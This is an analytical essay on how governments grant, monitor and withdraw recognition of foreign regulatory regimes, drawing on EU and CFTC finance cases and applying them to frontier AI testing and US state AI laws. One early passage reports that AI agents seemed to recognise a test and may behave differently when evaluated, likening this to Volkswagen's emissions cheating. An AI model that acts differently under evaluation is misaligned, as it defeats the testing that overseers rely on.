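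Governments could still rely more on a finding that a model can do something dangerous than on a finding that it can't. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular cyberattack on 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an institute that tries once has a 20% chance of seeing the attack succeed, while one that tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The two institutes could easily report opposite results. If one has a verified record of a successful attack, other governments should take the danger seriously even if their own testers failed to reproduce it. They should put much less trust in a report of no successful attacks, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or stopped too early.

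Repeatable results can also be wrong. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, so any laboratory using the standard procedure would have obtained the same misleading figures. Some agents in the third exercise seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation, and NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. If two governments use the same flawed test, their agreement adds little evidence that the model is safe.

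Recognition could begin with the institutes, as it did with the medicines inspectorates. Two governments could watch each other's staff run an evaluation, then have both institutes test the same unreleased model separately and record their conclusions before comparing them. If the institutes repeatedly reached the same decision about the same risk, each would have grounds to rely on the other for that kind of test. Britain and Canada took a small step in this direction in October 2026 by agreeing to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The announcement does not commit either country to accepting the other's results.

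## Granting, monitoring and withdrawing recognition

An authority that trusts a foreign regime, or at least its tests, still has to grant recognition through a legal decision. The design of that decision affects how soon the authority will notice that the facts have changed and how easily it can then withdraw recognition.

### Designing the decision

A decision can cover a whole regime or only some of its provisions. Recognising the whole regime helps firms most, because they can follow one rulebook, and it lets the foreign government adjust details. Recognising single provisions takes more drafting, but the authority can later withdraw one part and keep the rest. The European Commission can also limit a decision to certain products, kinds of firm or foreign supervisors.

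Attaching conditions to recognition suits a regime with a few gaps that firms can fill, as EU swap dealers do by holding the CFTC's minimum capital of $20 million. Conditions help less when the supervisor is weak, because firms cannot make their regulator more independent.

An expiry date forces the authority to review the evidence again, which is useful when it is partly relying on a forecast, for instance about a new regime or supervisors it has not worked with for long. But IOSCO warns that time limits can create legal uncertainty, and an authority can use an approaching date as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Open-ended recognition is easier for firms to plan around, but it is safe only if someone keeps monitoring the foreign regime.

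The authority can also treat large and small firms differently. EU law puts foreign clearing houses in two tiers. Those whose failure could threaten the EU's financial stability must meet extra conditions, and as a last resort the EU may require them to serve EU firms from an entity authorised in the EU. Japan requires a systemically important foreign clearing house to get a local licence but may exempt one with little effect on the Japanese market. But IOSCO notes that a small firm can still harm investors.

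An authority that wanted a lighter procedure for some AI developers would do better to base it on what their models can do than on the developers' size. Revenue or the number of users shows how much a country depends on a developer, but it is a poorer guide to risk, because a small company could release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

### Keeping watch

The Commission distinguishes monitoring from review. Monitoring means following how a decision works and what has changed abroad. In a review, the Commission checks every criterion and condition again, sometimes because it found a problem while monitoring.

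Under changes to EU law agreed in 2019, the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, securities and insurance each send the EU institutions a confidential annual report on equivalent countries. The monitoring behind these reports can be limited. The EBA, the banking authority, describes only two rounds, one in 2021 that covered a few jurisdictions and one in 2024 and 2025 that covered all 26. Seventeen of the 26 had been on the list since 2014.

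In the second round, the EBA asked each jurisdiction what had changed since the EU recognised it. It supplemented the answers with public sources and its own data, but did not verify how supervision worked or make site visits. A regulator whose supervision has got worse may not have noticed, or may leave it out of its answers. The insurance authority, by contrast, made an on-site assessment in Bermuda. Visiting all 26 banking jurisdictions would take far more staff, so the EBA could reasonably start with those where EU banks have the most at stake.

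Few authorities have a formal process for following foreign legal changes. IOSCO found in 2020 that most reconsider recognition only after a specific sign of trouble. Some therefore rely on foreign regulators or recognised firms to notify them. Regulators including the CFTC, ESMA and Hong Kong's securities commission have agreements under which each side tells the other about important changes to its rules. The SEC and ASIC, among others, also require recognised firms to report relevant changes in their home law. These duties work well for a new statute but are less likely to reveal that a regulator has lost half its inspectors or stopped fining anyone.

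IOSCO also encourages the assessing authority to give early warning of changes to its own rules, since these can end a foreign regime's equivalence even if that regime stays the same.

### When a firm breaks the foreign rule

If a swap dealer breaks a foreign rule that it was following in place of a US one, both its home regulator and the CFTC can act. Under its 2020 cross-border rule, the CFTC kept its powers to examine these dealers and to charge them with violating the corresponding US requirement. It also said that it would generally rely on the home regulator's oversight, and would consult that regulator when it examined a dealer.

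This left firms unsure when the CFTC would step in. In April 2024 it fined the Australian bank ANZ $500,000 (*In the Matter of Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Ltd*, 2024). ANZ used software to detect spoofing, in which traders mislead others by placing orders they intend to cancel. The software ran each day before one supplier's data had arrived, so it checked none of that data. ANZ took more than six months to notice, corrected the timing, and then let the same fault recur for about four months.

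The order cites only US law. But Pham (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Order*, accused her own agency, the CFTC, of alleging a breach of Australian law that Australian regulators had not pursued, and said the agency was "not qualified to interpret" that law. Her objection makes sense if ANZ was relying on Australian rules to meet its US duty to supervise traders, because the CFTC would then have had to decide that ANZ had broken those rules. However, the US did have its own interest in the case, because the unchecked trading orders included orders for futures traded on a Chicago exchange.

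In March 2025, the trade associations IIB, ISDA and SIFMA cited Pham's statement in their *Request for Guidance Concerning Substituted Compliance*. They asked CFTC staff not to seek enforcement unless the foreign regulator had made a final finding that the dealer broke that regulator's rules. Pham was by then the CFTC's acting chairman, and on 20 May staff published procedures that gave the associations most of what they wanted.

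Under these procedures, staff who suspect a material breach first consult the home regulator, and what happens next depends on its answer, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *CFTC Releases Guidance On Registered Non-U.S. Swap Entities Using Substituted Compliance* (2025).

| The home regulator's position | What CFTC staff do |
|---|---|
| **The dealer complied** | Close the inquiry |
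| **It has not decided yet** | Make no referral to the enforcement division |
| **It will not decide** | Treat the dealer as compliant and close the inquiry |
| **The dealer broke the rule, and the regulator is considering action or is satisfied with the remedy** | Make no referral |

Outside emergencies, this leaves mainly cases where the home regulator finds a breach, does not act on it, and is not satisfied with what the dealer has done about it. The breach must also be material. Staff consider, for example, whether managers knowingly concealed a problem or took unreasonably long to fix it.

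The CFTC staff procedures make an exception for "exigent or extraordinary circumstances". Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Staff Publishes Enforcement Referrals Procedure* (2025) reads this as also covering cases that the home regulator is still deciding. The examples are losses of US customers' money that the CFTC could recover, and imminent or continuing harm to US trading or financial stability. Staff took the wording of these examples from the associations' letter. Because the procedures are a staff policy, the CFTC keeps its legal powers, and later leaders could use those powers more freely.

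Deferring to the home regulator on the meaning of its own law is sensible, since a dealer could otherwise face two conflicting readings of one rule. Treating a refusal to decide as compliance is harder to justify, because a regulator that is short of staff or wants to protect a national champion can end an American inquiry by doing nothing.

This would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement. A host government could give the home regulator a fixed period to decide, say 30 days, and regain its freedom to act if the regulator did not. It would also need to be able to act sooner against a danger it could not reverse, such as the imminent release of a dangerous model's weights.

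### The credit-rating withdrawals of 2019

The Commission first withdrew equivalence in July 2019, although it had let temporary recognition expire before. The decisions concerned credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. EU banks can use recognised ratings to calculate how much capital they need. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore lost their equivalence, while Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept theirs.

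Canada and Australia had not weakened their rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019), which repealed Canada's equivalence, acknowledges that Canada still met the original conditions. But the EU had tightened its own law in 2013, and the new requirements applied to foreign regimes from 1 June 2018. They covered subjects including conflicts of interest, confidentiality, rating methods and fees. For example, the EU rules restrict a credit rating agency's freedom to rate a company if someone owns more than 10% of both, while Canada had only a general duty to manage conflicts.

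The European Commission did not always base its reasoning on outcomes. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019), on Australia, it accepted that different confidentiality rules gave credible protection. On most other points, it noted that Australia lacked a particular EU requirement, such as fees based on actual costs, without discussing whether this made Australian ratings less reliable. This fits poorly with its policy statement of the same day, which says that foreign rules need not be identical.

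Canada could probably have kept its equivalence. Its regulators had proposed amendments in 2017, and ESMA advised that these would be enough if they became law by June 2018. The regulators postponed them because Canadian rating agencies relied on endorsement instead of equivalence, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *Canadian securities regulators publish amendments relating to designated rating organizations* (2018). Under endorsement, an agency registered in the EU takes responsibility for a foreign agency's rating and must be able to show that the foreign agency meets standards as strict as the EU's.

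According to ESMA (2017), more than two thirds of the ratings that firms could use for regulatory purposes in the EU came through endorsement. Equivalence was for smaller agencies with no EU presence, and only four used it. A&O Shearman list two American agencies, one Japanese and one Mexican, all from countries that kept their equivalence status. Agencies in the five countries that lost it continued as before. Mondo Visione's *Ratings Issued By Credit Rating Agencies In Singapore* (2019) confirmed this for Singapore on the day of the repeal. The repeal mainly hurt any small agency that might later have wanted to enter the EU market without a partner there.

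Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, called the decision "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence", as quoted by MercoPress (2019). The lawyer Chris Bates called it a "warning shot" in FIA's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019). The Commission showed that it was willing to repeal a decision, but this was an easy case and provides little evidence of what the Commission would do if withdrawal were expensive.

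### Too late or too sudden

Even in this easy case, recognition continued after the basis for it had gone. The stricter standard applied from June 2018, but the five countries kept their equivalence until August 2019. The delay did little harm because nobody was using the equivalence. The same error did more harm in the case of Safe Harbour.

Withdrawing recognition too abruptly can also do more damage than the weakness it was meant to address. When ESMA approved ratings from the US, Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore in 2012, AFME (2012), a banking trade body, said losing them could have raised banks' capital requirements. Clearing houses are even harder to replace. Before Brexit, the Commission prepared temporary equivalence for UK clearing houses in case Britain left without a deal, because a sudden break could have threatened financial stability. It has since extended their recognition several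 times, and in January 2025 it extended it until June 2028.

The second error tends to cause the first. If an authority knows that withdrawal would be chaotic, it will be tempted to accept weak evidence that standards are being met, and the foreign government will know that it can let them slip. IOSCO reports that authorities generally treat revocation as a last resort. They may first add conditions, narrow the decision or put a time limit on it. If they revoke, IOSCO suggests notice and transition periods so that firms can reorganise, though it accepts that some risks are too urgent to allow this.

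The credit-rating withdrawals caused little disruption because firms could still enter the market through endorsement. An authority that wants to be able to withdraw recognition should therefore set up an alternative route before it grants recognition and firms come to depend on it.

### Review cycles and model generations

AI makes late withdrawal more likely. Suppose a developer releases a new generation of models every eight months, and another country reviews its recognition of the developer's home regime every four years. If an important change is equally likely at any time, the next review comes two years later on average. The five countries kept their equivalence for about 14 months after the EU's new standard applied. If the authority takes 14 months to act after its review, an average of 38 months will have passed since the change, and the developer will have released four or five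 generations.

Yearly reviews would cut the average wait to six months, but if the authority still took 14 months to act, the total would be 20 months, or two to three generations. It also has to decide faster, which is easier if it can suspend one provision without reopening the whole assessment.

Notice of legal changes won't be enough either, because protection can decline while the law stays the same. A security rule that kept criminals from copying last year's model may fail against attackers who have this year's model to help them. The authority could instead agree in advance on events that start a short review of the affected provisions:

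- a model crosses a stated level of dangerous capability
- someone steals a model's weights or gets past its main safeguards
- the foreign testing institute loses access to new models, or much of its staff

The list has to be short, because developers would gain little from recognition if every release put it in doubt, and they might prefer to follow both sets of rules.

An authority could also soften a withdrawal by applying it to new models first. Hospitals and companies that had built services on an older model could keep using it while the developer showed that its next one met domestic rules. The developer might do this through a local subsidiary that took responsibility for the new model, much as EU rating agencies do for the foreign ratings they endorse. But this works only if the authority has domestic rules and people who can test models against them. A country that had relied entirely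 on foreign supervision might have to choose between blocking a model its economy depends on and accepting a regime it no longer trusts.

Withdrawing recognition has less effect if the developer has published the model's weights. The authority can stop the developer from offering the model commercially, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running their copies.

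## How political aims enter the assessment and how to detect them

The credit-rating withdrawals of July 2019 had technical grounds, which the Commission published country by country. Four weeks earlier, it had let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges expire because it was unhappy with the progress of talks on a much wider treaty. Anyone who uses such decisions as evidence about a foreign regime has to distinguish technical grounds from political ones, and EU law doesn't make this easy.

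### What the Commission may consider

Equivalence decisions in finance are discretionary. In its 2019 policy statement, the European Commission said that, besides the technical criteria, it considers whether a decision would fit EU priorities on international sanctions, money laundering, terrorist financing and tax, as well as "other relevant external policy priorities". The last phrase is broad enough to cover almost anything the EU wants from another country.

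The Commission defends these factors as indicators of how much risk a country poses to EU markets and investors. This is convincing for money laundering, because a supervisor that overlooks criminal money may overlook other problems too. It is less convincing for tax, since a country can refuse to cooperate on tax and still run safe clearing houses. The European Parliament wants to go further than the Commission and, according to the law firm Allen & Overy, has called for equivalence to depend at least on satisfactory rules against tax evasion, tax avoidance and money laundering.

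Politics can enter before anyone compares the rules. The Commission first weighs the likely benefits for EU firms, so a country that matters little to them may never get an assessment. Politics can enter again after the assessment, when the Commission chooses whether to issue a favourable decision and how long it will last.

Some equivalence criteria concern market access. EU law on clearing houses requires the foreign country to have an equivalent system for recognising clearing houses from abroad. De Houwer and De Smet (2025), in *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third-Country Central Counterparties*, see this as a way to get EU clearing houses into foreign markets rather than a safeguard for financial stability. They compared the Commission's decisions on the UK, the US and Switzerland and concluded that the Commission is "a negotiator with two faces", because it insisted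 on something close to the EU's own rules for safety requirements such as margin but was flexible on recognition. The US has no real system for recognising foreign clearing houses, but the Commission accepted policies that US regulators had adopted during the negotiations, even though regulators can change policies faster than legislatures can change statutes.

### The Swiss stock exchanges

About 120 agreements govern relations between Switzerland and the EU. In 2014 the two sides began negotiating a treaty on how to interpret and update them. During the talks, the EU introduced an unrelated rule on share trading, which took effect in January 2018. If a share was traded in the EU, EU investment firms had to trade it on an EU venue or on a foreign exchange that the Commission had found equivalent.

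The Commission recognised exchanges in several important financial centres in time for the new rule. It initially recognised Swiss exchanges for only a year and made any extension conditional on "progress made towards the signature" of the treaty, according to *The consequences of Switzerland’s lost equivalence status* (2019), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. It extended the recognition once, to 30 June 2019. That June, the Swiss government asked for further assurances on state subsidies, wage protection and the free movement of EU citizens. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, offered clarifications but refused to renegotiate, and the recognition expired.

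None of those three subjects affects how safely a Swiss exchange handles trades. SIX (2019), which runs the main Swiss exchange, pointed out that the EU's technical authorities had found Swiss rules equivalent many times. SIX had an interest in the outcome, but the Commission itself had stated the link to the treaty.

The lapse threatened to stop EU firms from trading the shares of large Swiss companies in Zurich, because those shares also traded on EU venues. EU-based intermediaries generated more than half of all trading on the Swiss equity markets, according to ING economist de Montpellier (2019). The Swiss government had prepared a countermeasure in November 2018 and activated it on 1 July 2019. It prohibited EU venues from trading Swiss-listed shares, except those of companies also listed in the EU. Because the prohibited shares no longer traded in the EU, the EU's rule no longer applied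 to them, and EU firms could keep buying them in Zurich.

More than 300 Swiss shares left EU venues that day. Those venues had handled about 30% of Swiss turnover, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far*, which also reported a small fall in overall trading in the first week. SIX's chief executive said its volumes rose 26% in July, according to Swissinfo's *No sign of fall-out from EU spat, Swiss stock exchange chief says*. If SIX had started with 70% of the market and gained the other 30%, its volumes would have risen about 43%, so some trading may have stopped or moved elsewhere. One month is too short to be sure, and Bruegel found that volumes stayed within the range of earlier months.

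The pressure did not produce the treaty either. The Swiss government ended the talks in May 2021, and the two sides did not conclude negotiations on a new package until December 2024. By then the dispute over exchanges had lost most of its importance. In 2024 the EU narrowed its trading rule to shares with an identification code from the European Economic Area, so EU firms no longer needed an equivalence decision to trade Swiss shares in Zurich. This also removed the main reason for the Swiss ban. The EU made the change without any new finding about the quality of Swiss supervision.

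The Commission may also have had the UK in mind. FOW (2019), a trade publication, reported that the Commission feared setting a bad precedent for Brexit. If Switzerland had kept its market access while delaying the treaty, the UK might have expected similar terms.

### British clearing houses and share trading

The UK left the EU with financial rules that were almost entirely EU law. If similar rules were enough for equivalence, the UK should have received more equivalence decisions than any other country. Japan, which wrote its own rules, had 17 decisions by March 2017, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses EU’s Approach to Financial Services “Equivalence” Decisions* (2017). The law firm Debevoise warned in the same article that the remaining EU members might not accept having the main providers of a financial service outside the EU.

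When the UK left the single market at the end of 2020, the Commission had recognised only its clearing houses and its central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns securities. Both decisions were temporary, and the one on depositories expired in June 2021. The clearing-house decision of September 2020 was due to expire in June 2022, but the Commission extended it to June 2025, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, and then to 30 June 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Commission Implementing Decision extends temporary equivalence of UK CCPs* (2025).

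The EU did not grant equivalence to UK share-trading venues. On the first trading day of 2021, most trading in EU shares moved from London to venues inside the EU, and that month Amsterdam overtook London as Europe's largest centre for share trading.

Wang (2026) attributes the difference to how much the EU depends on each service (*The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets*, doctoral thesis, University of Glasgow). The table uses Wang's figures.

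| Service | How far the EU relies on the UK | UK status |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearing** | UK clearing houses cleared 75.8% of recorded euro-denominated contracts at the end of 2023, and EU ones 18.3% | Temporary equivalence |
| **Share trading** | Very little, since in many industries more than 99% of EU companies have their main listing in the EU | No equivalence |
| **Reinsurance** (insurance for insurers) | The UK is the main source among countries without equivalence, which together provided 16.76% of what EU insurers could recover from reinsurers in 2021 | No equivalence |

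Reinsurance fits this explanation poorly, because the EU relies on the UK there too. Wang attributes the refusal to rivalry and to doubts about whether UK rules would stay close to the EU's, whereas Switzerland had adapted its insurance rules and received equivalence. A simpler reason may be that refusal does the EU little harm, since EU insurers can still buy reinsurance from UK firms without equivalence, though on less favourable terms. If the EU had not recognised UK clearing houses, its banks would have had to move trillions of euros of contracts. The harm the EU would suffer by refusing seems to predict its decisions on the UK better than either the similarity of the rules or the EU's dependence.

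The Commission had a legitimate reason for caution. It said at the end of 2020 that it needed to know how far the UK planned to diverge from EU rules, and the UK has since passed laws that make divergence easier. De Houwer and De Smet found no substantive change to the UK's clearing rules by 2025, but recognition would continue to apply if the UK changed them later. The Commission could withdraw recognition if the rules got worse, but that is hard once firms rely on it, so an authority that expects divergence has some reason to refuse at the start.

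However, the Commission has also been open about wanting the clearing business. In its announcement, republished by EU Reporter as *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties*, it says the extension to 2028 gives the EU time to apply a new law that will make EU clearing houses more attractive and competitive. The Commission presents this as a way to reduce the EU's reliance on London, and therefore its risk. That is true, but the same policy would also suit a government that only wanted clearing jobs in Paris and Frankfurt. Since both aims lead to the same decision, we can't tell from the decision which one mattered more.

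### Do adequacy decisions follow trade?

In data protection, the opposite suspicion is that the Commission has been too generous to valuable trading partners. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, examines successful and unsuccessful assessments under the GDPR and its predecessor directive. It concludes that the Commission used to consider trade and therefore approved some countries that fell short of EU standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

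The decisions on the US are the best evidence that political aims enter the assessment. The US is the EU's most important partner in digital trade, and the Commission approved it again each time the Court of Justice annulled an earlier approval. The decision on Japan also came at a convenient moment, in January 2019, nine days before a trade agreement between Japan and the EU took effect. Vink (2023), in *EU Data Adequacy and Digital Trade*, criticises the Commission for overlooking a conflict between Japan's promises. Japan had promised the EU that it would block certain onward transfers of European data, but it had already promised other countries in trade agreements that data could flow freely. If it kept its promise to the EU, those countries might be able to bring a trade case against it.

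There is also evidence against a simple trade motive. Vistra's *The European Commission and data adequacy* lists Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man among the jurisdictions approved by 2021. None of these is a major market, while China and India, which are, have no adequacy decision. The small jurisdictions are weak evidence because the EU risks almost nothing by approving them, so their approval doesn't show whether the Commission would refuse a large partner with poor protection. China and India are a better test, and they suggest that trade can help a country with borderline protection but not one whose system is far from the EU's.

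Trade statistics don't show whether political aims influenced the EU's adequacy decisions. In *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club*, Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues study how the 14 decisions made between 2000 and 2020 relate to digital trade. Earlier estimates associated adequacy with a 6 to 14% rise in digital trade, driven mostly by the US. But trade should rise after any decision that makes it easier to send data, whatever the Commission's reasons for adopting it. To show a motive, a researcher would have to compare countries with similar protection and find that the larger trading partners were more likely to be approved, and so few decisions provide hardly enough pairs to compare.

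It also matters when trade influenced the process. In a 2017 communication, the Commission openly listed commercial ties among its reasons for approaching some countries before others. This is a sensible use of limited staff if the countries approached first have to meet the same standard as the rest.

### What bargaining does to standards

Quaglia (2015) explained the EU's turn to equivalence after the financial crisis as an attempt to restore stability while keeping its financial industry competitive. In *The importance of being equivalent*, James and Quaglia (2019) write that the UK hoped to keep the EU open to foreign firms and products, many of which were managed from London. France, Germany and others wanted to bring foreign rules into line with the EU's so that crises elsewhere would not spread to them. Equivalence also gave the EU leverage in negotiations, above all with the US. James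 and Quaglia expected the EU to become more restrictive after Brexit because it would lose its main advocate of openness and its largest financial centre would become foreign, and the UK's experience since then fits that forecast.

In Wang's three models, the EU uses equivalence to draw Switzerland and smaller markets towards its own rules, to limit its exposure to the UK, and to bargain with the US. These models are plausible, but Wang derived them from the same cases they are meant to explain. The UK model can be tested in 2028. It predicts that the Commission will be more willing to let recognition end if EU clearing houses have won much of London's euro business by then.

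The broadest comparison is *Muscle Matters* (2025), which covers eleven areas of financial regulation in both the US and the EU, or 22 cases. It codes each case by how easily foreign firms could operate under its rules, for instance by following their home rules instead. Six cases counted as "integrationist" in 2014 and 18 in 2020. The paper argues that the number rose because both sides had built up the capacity to control foreign firms' access to their markets. Each tried to impose its approach on the other and failed, and both then made concessions to avoid disrupting their markets.

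*Muscle Matters* reports that rules stayed strict on both sides as they became more compatible, whereas they should have weakened if this bargaining had been a cover for deregulation. Posner and Quaglia (2026), in *Financial regulatory conundrums in the North Atlantic*, likewise describe sustained strictness from the crisis to 2020. *Muscle Matters* relies on its authors' own coding decisions and covers only two very powerful jurisdictions, but it is still good evidence that political bargaining doesn't have to lower protection.

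Smaller countries have less to bargain with, but some can still push back. EU margin rules once gave some European companies exemptions that their Asian counterparts couldn't use. Wang recounts that Japanese authorities and banks signalled they would look for alternatives, and the dispute ended when the EU recognised Japan's margin rules as equivalent in 2019. Switzerland's countermeasure worked because EU firms wanted to keep trading Swiss shares. A country would have had neither option if the EU could easily do without its firms.

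### Warning signs

Critics object to bargaining that authorities present as technical judgement. Defenders reply that an authority has to answer for the damage if a foreign firm fails, so it must be free to refuse even when the paperwork is in order. These positions are more compatible than they sound. An authority can keep its discretion and still be honest about how it used it. Outsiders can look for three signs that it has not been:

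- it treats similar regimes differently
- it sets deadlines that follow the calendar of some other negotiation
- it gives no reasons, or gives reasons unrelated to protection

| Case | Similar regimes treated differently? | Deadline tied to other talks? | Reasons about protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swiss exchanges, 2019** | Yes, a short recognition where others had no time limit | Yes, to the wider treaty | No, it simply expired |
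| **UK clearing houses** | Yes, temporary where the US decisions are open-ended | No, but tied to the EU's plans for its own industry | Yes |
| **UK share trading** | Yes, other countries' exchanges have equivalence | Unclear | No decision, so no formal reasons |
| **Credit ratings, 2019** | No clear sign, since the same new standard applied to all nine countries | No | Yes, for each country |

Each sign can appear without a political aim. Two UK clearing houses are systemically important to the EU, while none of the recognised American ones is, so stricter terms for the UK may reflect a larger risk. A deadline can be a reasonable way to make a country finish a promised reform. Missing reasons may mean only that officials haven't started work. The Swiss case is convincing because all three signs suggest a political aim and the Commission had put the link to the treaty in writing.

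In ambiguous cases, it helps to ask whether anyone would be safer if the foreign government did what the authority wanted. Investors might be safer if Argentina adopted the EU's rules on conflicts of interest at rating agencies. But Swiss acceptance of the EU's position on wage protection would not have made people who bought shares in Zurich any safer.

These signs reveal unfair refusals more reliably than undeserved approvals, because a country that has been approved rarely complains. A more useful test for approvals is to ask what evidence would have led the authority to refuse. This will matter for frontier AI because most governments rely on models from a few American and Chinese developers. Cutting off those models could harm these governments more than losing a foreign stock exchange, so they may be tempted to approve first and look for reasons afterwards.

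### Testing the remedies

Published criteria would tell a foreign government what it has to do. EU law lets the Commission adopt a list of criteria for clearing-house decisions, but it had not done so when De Houwer and De Smet wrote in 2025, so they tried to infer common principles from its past decisions. A list would not have preserved the recognition of Swiss exchanges, because the Commission let it lapse without finding that they had failed a criterion. Criteria restrain an authority only if it has to follow them, or at least disclose when it is deciding on other grounds.

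**An independent assessor** could supply a verdict that negotiators didn't write. The EU has tried something close to this for investment funds. A 2011 law provided for a "passport" that would let foreign fund managers market their funds across the EU, with technical advice from ESMA. In 2016 ESMA assessed 12 countries and gave five of them unqualified positive advice. That advice did not bind the Commission, which has never activated the passport, even for those five countries. Wang cites Brexit as one reason, since the UK managed some 37% of the fund assets managed in the EU.

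The advice still had some value because it showed the gap between the technical and political verdicts. The assessor would also need to be independent of others besides the negotiators. Wang argues that equivalence has helped concentrate supervisory power in ESMA, which therefore has a stake in how the system develops. A panel drawn from several countries would reduce this problem but create others.

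**Court review** has worked best against approvals. Individuals whose data was at risk could challenge the EU's adequacy decisions for the United States, and judges could check the text of those decisions against a legal standard. Swiss exchanges had a much weaker position, because recognition was discretionary and an expiry leaves no new decision to annul. Judges could more easily require the authority to explain itself than tell it what to conclude. Court review is also slow. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years before judges struck it down, and the Swiss dispute would have been over before most cases reached judgment.

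**Reciprocal commitments** deal with bargaining directly. Two governments could agree on the criteria, a notice period before withdrawal, and a ban on linking recognition to unrelated disputes, with arbitration if one side breaks the agreement. World trade law already has a mild version for services, which bars a country from using recognition to discriminate between others. But the stronger party has the least reason to sign. *Muscle Matters* suggests that the US and the EU accommodated each other because neither could win. Switzerland was in a weaker position against the EU. An authority that signs also gives up some freedom to act on dangers the agreement didn't foresee, so it would need an emergency exception, which it could also abuse.

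A more modest change would be to publish two documents. In the first, technical staff would say whether the foreign regime achieves the required outcomes, and on what evidence. In the second, the political authority would decide whether to grant recognition and give its reasons, which could include sanctions or a stalled treaty. If the authority departed from the technical finding, it would have to say so within a fixed time. Under this arrangement, the Commission could have declined to renew Switzerland's recognition while stating that Swiss exchanges met its standards. Switzerland would still have lost its access, but it would have been clear that the decision was not a judgement about its exchanges.

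The first document is the useful one for a government comparing AI rules. Counting EU recognition decisions would rank the UK's financial rules far below Japan's, even though the UK's rules began as a copy of the EU's.

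## Equivalence clauses in frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois each include a form of substituted compliance in their frontier AI laws. A state agency can name a federal rule on reporting AI incidents, and a developer may then follow that rule instead of the state's. Lawyers haven't settled on a name for this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls it a safe harbor, while *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, uses "federal reciprocity". The second name is misleading because the federal government gives the states nothing in return.

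### California's clause, step by step

In addition to the usual 15-day deadline, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal alternative is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of the same section, 22757.13.

The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document by adopting a regulation. The document must at least match the state's reporting standards and be intended to address catastrophic risk, but a document with that purpose could still do little to reduce the risk. The office does not have to designate any document, even one that plainly qualifies.

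A developer that wants to rely on the designated document declares its intent to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The developer's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, still apply.

A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard breaks California law if it falls short of that standard, even if it would have satisfied California's own rule. Suppose the federal guidance sets a seven-day deadline and the developer reports on the tenth day. That is a violation, although the report would have met the state's 15-day deadline. The developer accepted the stricter deadline in return for having one procedure to follow.

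It is less clear whether the developer would face a penalty for the mistake. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident "as required by" section 22757.13, and a court might have to decide whether those words include the federal deadline. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty provision doesn't cover them.

The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes its regulation. The office must revoke the regulation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions, but the law sets no review date and gives nobody the specific task of watching for changes. A federal agency can often rewrite guidance faster than a state can repeal a regulation, so California could easily act late, as the EU did with foreign credit rating rules.

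This assessment is much more limited than the CFTC's assessments of foreign capital rules. The office has to compare reporting standards, but it doesn't have to check whether any federal official reads the reports or acts on them. The clause also doesn't expressly allow the office to fill a gap by imposing a condition, as the CFTC did with its $20 million floor.

California may not find out that a developer has missed the federal standard, because the federal document doesn't need to require reports to the state. If incident reporting is meant to give timely warning of a danger to officials who can protect Californians, a federal rule could match the state's wording and still fail, because the federal agency might not pass the report on. California's emergency office must also publish yearly statistics on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. If most developers switched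 to federal reporting, those statistics would cover very few incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York legislators addressed this problem. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains nearly the same clause as California's, but it requires a developer that relies on a federal standard to send each incident report to the state at the same time as to federal authorities. This adds almost no burden for the developer, and the state doesn't have to depend on the federal government to share information. Cooley describes the same requirement in the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026.

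| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect from** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Who decides** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the Attorney General |
| **May or must designate** | May, by regulation | May, by regulation | Must, on its website |
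| **What has to be equivalent** | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits |
| **What the developer can satisfy this way** | The state's incident reporting rules | The state's incident reporting rules | The whole act, on its wording |
| **Copies of reports to the state** | No | Yes | No |
| **If the conditions lapse** | The office must revoke the designation | The office must revoke the designation | The agency must update its guidance |

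All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, but New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. The seven-day guidance in the example above would be stricter than California's rule but would allow more than twice as much time as the other two states do, so only California could easily designate it.

Even rules that allow the same number of hours might not be equivalent, because the clock can start at different times. An agency that compared only the deadlines would miss this. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If a federal rule started the clock only when the developer had confirmed the incident, and confirming it took three weeks, the report would arrive more than three weeks after the developer first suspected it.

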